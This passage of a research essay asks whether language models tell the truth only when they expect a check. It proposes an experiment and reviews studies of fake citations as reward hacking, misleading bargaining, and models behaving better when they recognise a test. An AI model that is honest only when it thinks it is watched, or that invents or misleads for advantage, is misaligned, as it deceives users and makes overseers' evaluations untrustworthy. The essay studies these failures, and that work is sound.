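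Simhi and colleagues tested a different kind of pressure, on questions that three small models had answered correctly six times out of six. A strict prompt required complete accuracy. A lax prompt described a hard test on which a student called Bob needed only 50% to pass and would do better to guess than leave a blank. The models got 4% to 12% of the questions wrong with the strict prompt and 4% to 14% with the lax one. They made more errors with the lax prompt in all six comparisons, but always by less than 3 percentage points. The lax prompt also contained typing errors and described Bob as the weaker student, so even this small difference may have had other causes.

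### An experiment that would test it

Petrocelli varied together how much people knew, whether they were obliged to give an opinion, and whether they expected to be checked. No published experiment seems to have done the same with language models while separately measuring what the models believe. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run.

Researchers could ask whether invented bridges have weight limits, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. In half the cases the user would be a haulier who hopes there is no limit, and in the other half a resident who hopes there is one. This would distinguish a model that pleases users from one that prefers saying "no". Half the prompts would include a fact sheet, which would list a limit for some bridges and rule one out for others, at random.

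The prompt would either let the model skip the question or require an answer. It would also state either that an engineer will compare the answer with official records or that nobody will. No version would mention the reader's education or opinions, which varied along with the reader's ability to check in the experiments with biographies.

The notices should be the same length and ask for answers of the same length. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) found in *Phare* that 11 of 17 models were significantly worse at resisting misinformation when told to be brief. Researchers would also need to ask each question neutrally in a separate conversation to confirm that the model had understood the sheet. An internal probe would be a useful second measure, since training can distort a model's answers to neutral questions too.

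When there is a sheet, a simple measure of how far claims depend on it is

dependence = P(claims a limit, if the sheet lists one) − P(claims a limit, if the sheet rules one out)

This is 1 for a model that always follows the sheet and 0 for one that ignores it. A consistent liar would score −1. Suppose the experiment gave these made-up results for one model:

| Stage of training | Told that an engineer will check | Told that nobody will check | Difference |
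|---|---|---|---|
| Before approval training | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| After approval training | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The effect of expecting a check grew by 0.35 over approval training, which would be good evidence that the training had made the model's truthfulness depend on that expectation. Testing only the finished model would show the gap of 0.40 but not how much of it came from approval training.

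*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows why it matters to compare a trained model with its earlier version. The researchers followed the same base models through successive stages of training and found a large rise in invented citations. A prompt that called for citations shifted the rate of invention in one direction before that training and in the opposite direction after it. The researchers had predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to invent was strongest, but it wasn't, so it may reflect a general habit more than a response to the chance of going undetected.

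Without a sheet, the model can't know the answer, and researchers would count how often it makes a definite claim anyway. If models behave like Petrocelli's participants, the warning about the engineer should reduce these claims mainly when the model is free to skip the question.

Some misleading answers would contain no false claim. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models bargained with private information. By one judge's ratings, they rarely lied outright but often misled the other side or withheld something useful. Researchers would therefore need to score both an answer's literal content and what the haulier would conclude from it.

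They could also distinguish deception from indifference with a comparison from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026). A trading model that has used inside information benefits from denying it, while one that hasn't gains nothing by falsely confessing. If a model says something false only when it benefits from misleading people, that benefit probably influences its choice. For the bridges, they would check whether false answers favour what each user hopes to hear.

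If the notice had no effect, the reason could be that training never connected such notices with stricter judging. A follow-up could train two copies of the model. For one copy, the notice would correctly predict whether a checker would score the answer, and for the other it would be random. If only the first copy became more careful when warned about checks on new subjects, it would have learned to expect them. A developer should avoid releasing such a model, because it might be careful only when warned.

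### When a model takes itself to be tested

Telling a model that nobody will check its answer may not make it expect no check, because such a prompt looks a lot like a test. According to research reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. Strengthening or weakening a model's internal representation of being tested can change its behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect vary between models.

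Much of the evidence suggests that models behave better when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, but cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions and made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

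These results concern refusals and misconduct, not whether a model's factual claims match its beliefs. Covert action comes closest, since it involves concealing something. Truthfulness is probably affected too, but nobody seems to have measured this directly.

Even a moderate effect would make honesty scores misleading. Suppose a model is honest 95% of the time when it takes a prompt for a test and 70% of the time otherwise. If it takes 80% of a benchmark's prompts for tests, it will score 90%. If it takes only 10% of real conversations for tests, it will be honest in 72.5% of them. The benchmark would overstate the model's honesty with users by 17.5 points, even if it had no errors. A model that was better at spotting tests would score higher without being more honest with users.

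Developers can't search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested to rule out that it is more truthful when it expects a check. In one experiment, training a model on documents about how evaluations work raised its scores on safety tests, although the model never mentioned that it might be in a test.

Realistic tests, like the scientists' requests that Brueckner and colleagues used, are presumably harder to recognise as tests. On those requests, GPT-5.6 Luna overclaimed less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, though the two models' overall scores were nearly the same. So developers probably can't count on models becoming more honest just because they become more capable.

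### Training a concern for truth

Developers could instead try to train a concern for truth that doesn't depend on expecting a check. Anthropic describes such an aim in its January 2026 constitution, a document it uses in training that explains how it wants its Claude models to behave and why. Anthropic wants Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, and to express no more or less confidence than it has. It also wants Claude to do careful work even if nobody will check it, and to behave the same whether or not anyone is observing.

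These honesty rules cover sincere assertions, so Claude can still brainstorm or write a persuasive essay on request. Frankfurt made a similar exception for bull sessions. If a model followed the rules, its claims would depend on its beliefs even where training had not checked those claims. But the constitution is a statement of intent, so it isn't evidence of how far training achieves that intent.

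Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that some training can carry over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not results on separate audits.

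That test measured misconduct, not factual truthfulness. By analogy, a model that learns why it shouldn't invent a date might be honest about more subjects than a model that only loses reward for wrong dates, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

Such training may not usually carry over, however. Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement concerns alignment training in general, so it doesn't show that honesty training in particular fails. Both findings can be true if well-chosen training material can make the training carry over, but this is difficult to do reliably.

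The experiments that measured truthfulness itself were narrower. In the customer-service study, honesty training significantly reduced lying under a business incentive, but the researchers measured this on the same kind of task. Chen, Asai and colleagues' models learned to abstain on new sets of factual questions, and models trained to confess factual errors later admitted to secret objectives. These are encouraging signs that honesty can spread beyond the examples a developer checks, though the experimenters still had to ask for the confessions.

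Studies of simulated markets also suggest that checks are not enough. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), models acted as experts who, like car mechanics, sold a service whose quality customers couldn't judge. A rule that prevented experts from charging for work they hadn't done changed little, because they could still choose the wrong treatment. They kept making dishonest choices unless their instructions explicitly told them to care about others. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports a similar benefit from instructions about social preferences. Both studies measured honest dealing rather than truthful statements, and following an instruction to care is weaker than having a lasting disposition to do so.

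Training for character can have the same problem as approval training. If a judge scores answers for honesty but can't check the facts, a model can earn reward by sounding candid, for example by adding a modest caveat to an invented date. A developer could test for this by training one copy of a model on a document such as the constitution and giving another copy the same amount of unrelated training. Neither copy's training would include examples of honesty in, say, reports on its own work. If the first copy then reported on its work more accurately than the second in conversations that gave no sign of a test, the training would have taught it more than how to sound honest.
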